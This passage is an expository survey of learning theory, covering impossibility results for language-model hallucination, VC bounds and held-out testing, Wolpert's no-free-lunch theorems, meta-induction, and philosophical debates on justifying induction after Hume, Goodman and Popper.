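Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent errors. They study an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, without questions or abstentions. Suppose that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that there are at most a thousandth as many facts as unseen statements. Then, with probability at least 90 per cent, at least 99 per cent of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false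 ones. A calibrated model has to make unseen statements, but any other model that makes them errs too. The result depends mainly on the condition that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes a model that can reason its way to new truths. The framework also counts as false any statement that its source of text could not produce, even if it is true.

A different kind of impossibility result uses computability theory to prove that every model errs on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the practical importance of this result. Such inputs may be extremely rare. Similarly, the missing mass tends to zero as text from one fixed source accumulates, though sometimes slowly.

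When a model has not seen a fact and cannot look it up, the main remedy is therefore to abstain, but common tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. This lowered the share of correct answers from 49 to 42 per cent, but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they subtracted a point for each error.

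### What a practitioner may infer from a VC bound

Suppose an engineer has 50,000 labelled images and a network whose VC dimension is in the millions. The lower bound implies that she can't promise a low error in advance for every possible labelling, whichever learner she uses. If the dimension were small enough for the upper bound to be well below 1, she would have a guarantee that assumes only that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the images she will classify.

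The bound does not imply that the network will predict badly, or that a network with a smaller VC dimension will do better. Low training error isn't evidence that the network will predict well either, since the Inception network fitted random labels as well as true ones. If a fraction q of labels are unavoidably wrong, a network that fits every training label has a training error of 0 but a risk of at least q, however many examples it was trained on.

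Testing the trained network on held-out images measures how well it works. If the network's 85.75 per cent test accuracy was measured on 10,000 images that played no part in training or choosing it, its risk is below 15.8 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. This calculation does not use the VC dimension.

An average over test examples can still hide errors on rare cases. If 1 per cent of test questions concern facts that appeared at most once in a language model's training text, the model could get all of them wrong and still score 99 per cent. Measuring that weakness requires a separate test of only such questions.

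## What the bound means for the justification of induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify it, because logic alone does not show that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and an argument from past experience assumes that they do. Lower bounds in learning theory make part of this argument precise. The starkest bound concerns classes of infinite VC dimension, such as the class of all functions on an infinite domain, which excludes no rule.

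### Infinite VC dimension

Devroye and Lugosi note that if d is infinite, then for every learner and every n, some noise-free distribution keeps the expected error above a universal constant. This follows from the finite bound

(d − 1)/(2en) · (1 − 1/n),

whose proof uses only a shattered set of d points. When d is infinite, H shatters a set of n + 1 points for every n, so we can put n + 1 in place of d. The factor n cancels, which leaves

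(1/(2e)) · (1 − 1/n).

This is at least 0.09 for n ≥ 2 and approaches 0.18.

With N shattered points, the equal-mass bound gives a better constant, ½(1 − n/N). For n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 0.495. The constant can therefore be any number below ½. It cannot exceed ½, because guessing by coin flips has an expected error of ½ on every distribution.

The bad distribution again depends on n, so the result is compatible with the existence of universally consistent learners.

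### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a different result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with three breakfasts. Each morning, a method predicts from the outcomes of earlier days whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A method needs a prediction for each of the seven records of earlier outcomes it might face, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods. Every method has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three, and 1 in one.

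For any method, only one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, because each day's outcome has to match the method's prediction on a hit and differ from it on a miss. Of the eight possible patterns, one has no misses, three have one, three have two, and one has three. If all histories count equally, every method therefore has an average error of ½.

Classification works the same way. Suppose bowls differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds, and the learner has seen six of them. Four labellings of the other two kinds remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one labelling, about one kind in two labellings, and about neither in one.

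Wolpert's theorem describes a learner's average performance over all labellings, weighted equally, while a minimax bound describes its performance on the worst distribution. The proof of a minimax bound also averages over labellings, but only to show that at least one is bad for the learner, so the bound itself does not depend on the weights. Wolpert's conclusion is a statement about the average, so its significance depends on whether there is good reason to weight all labellings equally.

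The two results also differ in that a minimax bound counts errors on all points, while Wolpert's theorem counts only errors on points outside the sample. Suppose coin flips determine the labels of 1,000 equally likely points. After 1,000 examples, a learner that memorises the labels it has seen has an expected error of 0.18 over all points, and one that reverses them has 0.82. Both have an expected error of ½ on unseen points. The distinction matters less on large domains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of 40 yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million examples, the two kinds of expected error then differ by less than about one in a million.

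### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue from these results as follows.

1. For every learner, there is a data source on which it does badly although another learner would do well.
2. Logic and mathematics cannot rule out that our own source is of this kind.
3. Past experience cannot rule it out either, because drawing a conclusion from experience takes a learner, and the same doubt applies to that learner.
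4. We are justified in using a learner only if we have reason to believe that it will do well on our source.
5. So we are not justified in using any learner.

The theorems prove only that every learner fails on some possible source. This strengthens Hume's point about logic. Everyone accepts that induction can go wrong occasionally, but on such a source the learner is not even likely to succeed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this covers only half of Hume's argument. No theorem about sample sizes establishes the other half, the charge of circularity.

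If all learners really were equally good on average, nobody would have grounds for preferring one to another, and the sceptic would not need the charge of circularity. This argument depends entirely on the average being uniform.

### What the uniform average assumes

Giving every history the same weight amounts to treating the outcomes as independent fair coin flips. After 1,000 tasty breakfasts in a row, the history that continues with T has the same weight as the one that continues with N, so the probability of a tasty breakfast tomorrow is still ½. All learners do equally well because the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald side with earlier critics who called equal weighting an assumption that learning is impossible.

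Other weights give different results. Suppose each number of tasty days, from zero to three, has weight 1/4, divided equally among the histories with that number. TTT then has weight 1/4 and TTN has 1/12, so after two tasty days the probability of a third is 3/4. A method that predicts T on the first day and afterwards repeats the previous day's outcome has an average error of 0.39. If it predicts the opposite of the previous day's outcome instead, its average error is 0.61. Equal treatment alone can't settle which weighting to use, because one treats histories equally and the other treats frequencies equally.

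In the 1990s, Wolpert responded by averaging over the weightings too. He argued that for every weighting that favours one learner, another favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that one can again ask why all weightings should count equally. The mathematics supports them, since the uniform average of all weightings is the uniform weighting itself.

Wolpert's later papers put less emphasis on the uniform distribution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls it a tool for proving results about other distributions, and Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, says it is a category error to read an epistemic assumption into it. He now stresses a trade-off. A learner that beats another on some labellings must lose by the same total amount on the rest, so anyone who prefers it has to argue that it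 does better in the actual world. Arguing that the world is not uniform is not enough, because either learner could do better in a non-uniform world.

Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, which chooses the learner with the lowest error on held-out data. Anti-cross-validation chooses the learner with the highest. Without some assumption about the source, nobody can prove that cross-validation does better than anti-cross-validation on unseen points. Wolpert sees the same practice in science, where researchers prefer theories that correctly predicted new experiments, and he says nobody has formalised the assumption behind it.

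This reading is harder to dismiss, because the trade-off follows from arithmetic. But it gives no reason to expect the cases in which anti-cross-validation wins. Wolpert also notes that the trade-off can be uneven. For example, one learner might beat another by 3 in one situation and lose by 1 in each of three others. The differences add up to zero, but the first learner never loses by much. He speculates that such comparisons might one day justify cross-validation.

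### Counting failures without an average

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compares a method's successes with its failures without assigning probabilities to them. The method reads an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before seeing it. Suppose it succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Every method then succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. After its last mistake, the method's predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so a finite string of digits determines each sequence on which it succeeds, and there are only countably many such strings.

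Some methods are still strictly better than others, contrary to the slogan that all methods are equivalent. If a method fails on some sequence, a second method can predict the digits of that sequence for as long as the data match it, and copy the first method once they don't. The second method succeeds wherever the first one does, and on one more sequence. It can be improved in the same way, and so on without end, so there is no best method.

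If a method only needs its share of mistakes to approach zero, the successes are uncountable as well. They are still "meagre", a topological notion of smallness that Belot explains with a game. Two players take turns adding digits to a string, and the second player wants the method to fail. The successes are meagre exactly when the second player can always win. One winning strategy is to double the length of the string at every turn, making each new digit the opposite of the method's prediction. After each such turn, at least half of the predictions so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes cannot approach zero.

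However, a meagre set can be probable. The sequences in which the share of 1s approaches ½ form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's theorems show that every method succeeds only on a meagre set of the possible sequences, but they don't establish how likely a method is to fail.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the sceptic by questioning what a learner is. The no-free-lunch theorem treats it as a function from data to classifiers. But ERM has no output until someone also supplies a hypothesis class, so it is better described as a function of two inputs, data and a model. It makes little sense to ask whether such a method does well in general. We can ask whether it does well relative to the model it receives, and for a finite class F the answer is yes. On every distribution, ERM's expected excess risk is at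 most

√( ln|F| / (2n) ).

With 1,000 hypotheses and 100,000 examples, this is 0.6 per cent. For infinite classes, a bound in terms of the VC dimension replaces the one in terms of ln|F|. Anti-ERM, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample, comes equally close to the worst hypothesis in F. In this relative sense, ERM has a justification that anti-ERM lacks.

This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, by which both methods have an average error of ½ on unseen points. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict for domains so large that the two kinds of error are nearly equal. Both results can then hold only if, under the uniform average, the best and worst hypotheses in F have nearly the same risk. In the example, the average risk of each is within about 0.6 percentage points of ½. ERM does find nearly the best hypothesis, but under the uniform average even the best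 one predicts little better than chance.

Their answer belongs to what philosophers call the local view of induction. Elliott Sober objects to Hume's idea that all inductive inferences rest on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sober argues that every inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A doctor who classifies scans and an engineer who filters spam rely on different assumptions, and each can defend theirs separately.

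One objection is that the choice of model then needs a justification. If someone chose F because similar classes had worked before, that was another inductive inference with its own assumptions, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but reply that the regress soon leads outside machine learning, because people did not arrive at most of their assumptions by running an algorithm. That leaves Hume's original problem, which the no-free-lunch theorems have not made any deeper. Another objection is that ERM has a bias towards taking the sample at face value. They answer that this bias comes from assuming that examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and is provably right under that assumption.

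The reply does not refute the sceptic, because it concedes that no learner has an absolute justification, but it does explain how some methods can still be better than others. Testing on held-out examples also limits the regress, because the test does not depend on our reasons for choosing F. But no such test can establish Hume's uniformity principle, which in probabilistic form is the assumption that future cases will come from the same source as past ones.

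Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that some learners do not separate cleanly into a method and a model. In deep learning, the training algorithm supplies part of the real assumption, so a justification relative to the class of all networks with a given architecture explains little of deep learning's success.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz does without the assumption of a single source. He considers a pool of m prediction methods, which may include fortune-tellers as well as scientists. His "meta-inductive" method predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. If the loss on each prediction lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, then on every possible sequence of events the method's average success after n rounds falls short of the best candidate's by at most

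1.77 · √( ln m / n ).

For ten candidates, this is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.85 after 100,000. Copying the most successful candidate so far has no such guarantee, because the current leader might fail in every round.

Apart from the constant, this formula matches the one for ERM, with the pool in place of the hypothesis class. Both guarantees are relative to a chosen set. Meta-induction needs no distribution, but it is guaranteed only to come close to the best record in the pool, which may be poor. This is why it is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If the events are fair coin flips, all the candidates have an average error of ½, and so does the meta-inductive method.

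Schurz then argues for ordinary induction in two steps. He first uses mathematics to justify following whichever methods have been most successful, then points to experience, which shows that inductive methods have been more successful than fortune-telling. Wolpert counts the theorem as one of several "free lunches" and doubts that it helps to justify science, where researchers compare only a few theories and do not revise their choice after every result. He also accuses Schurz of favouring the weighting that treats frequencies equally. Schurz rejects this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), and the theorem supports him because it holds for every sequence and uses no weighting.

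In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg also points out that people keep inventing new methods, so the argument needs a notion of optimality that allows the pool to grow. The formula suggests that the shortfall still vanishes as long as ln m grows more slowly than n. Schurz has proved a theorem for pools that grow in this way.

### VC dimension as a test of reliability

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, use VC theory to say when induction is justified. For them, a method's justification depends on its reliability, meaning how likely it is to reach correct conclusions. Their "enumerative induction" is ERM, which is reliable for exactly the learnable classes, those with finite VC dimension. For richer classes they recommend structural risk minimisation, which divides the class into nested subclasses of growing VC dimension and balances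 a rule's fit to the data against the VC dimension of its subclass. This method is universally consistent but has no guaranteed rate of convergence.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, object that predicting reliably is not the same as finding true theories. When data are scarce, a polynomial of too low a degree can predict better than one of the correct degree. Harman and Kulkarni had suggested that structural risk minimisation gives us reason to think we are not brains in vats. The reviewers reply that the vat hypothesis can make exactly the same predictions as ordinary science, so predictive reliability can't favour either. They also describe a case in which the data do not all come from a single distribution. Nicotine stains on clothes predict lung cancer, but a government laundry programme would not prevent the disease, because it would change the distribution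 from which the rule was learned.

In *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, Lauc (2018) argues that these theorems formalise Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction rather than Hume's argument. Goodman observed that any set of observations fits many patterns that continue differently. All emeralds seen so far are green, but they also fit the rule "green until 2100 and blue afterwards". If a class shatters a set, then for every labelling of part of that set, it contains hypotheses that fit those labels but disagree on the rest. A finite VC dimension limits how large a shattered set can be, but it does not settle Goodman's question of which class to start with.

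The restriction to a limited class also resembles Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be falsifiable. Popper compared theories by how few observations could refute them. Harman and Kulkarni's "Popper dimension" is the largest number p such that no p observations could refute the theory. For half-planes it is 2, because three points on a line can refute the claim that some half-plane fits. The VC dimension is 3, because it requires only one set of three points that cannot refute the claim, however they are labelled. In 100 dimensions the Popper dimension is still 2, while the VC dimension is 101. Only the VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs.

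Popper also linked simplicity to the number of adjustable parameters, but that number is a poor guide, since the sine classifiers have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. He wanted scientists to seek out refutations, whereas VC theory assumes the learner does not choose its examples. He also denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. On both views, though, a good fit counts for something only if it could easily have failed. Half-planes can produce only 382 of the 1,048,576 possible labelings of 20 points in the plane when no three points lie on a line. If a half-plane fits 20 random examples, that is evidence that it will predict well, provided the next example comes from the same source.
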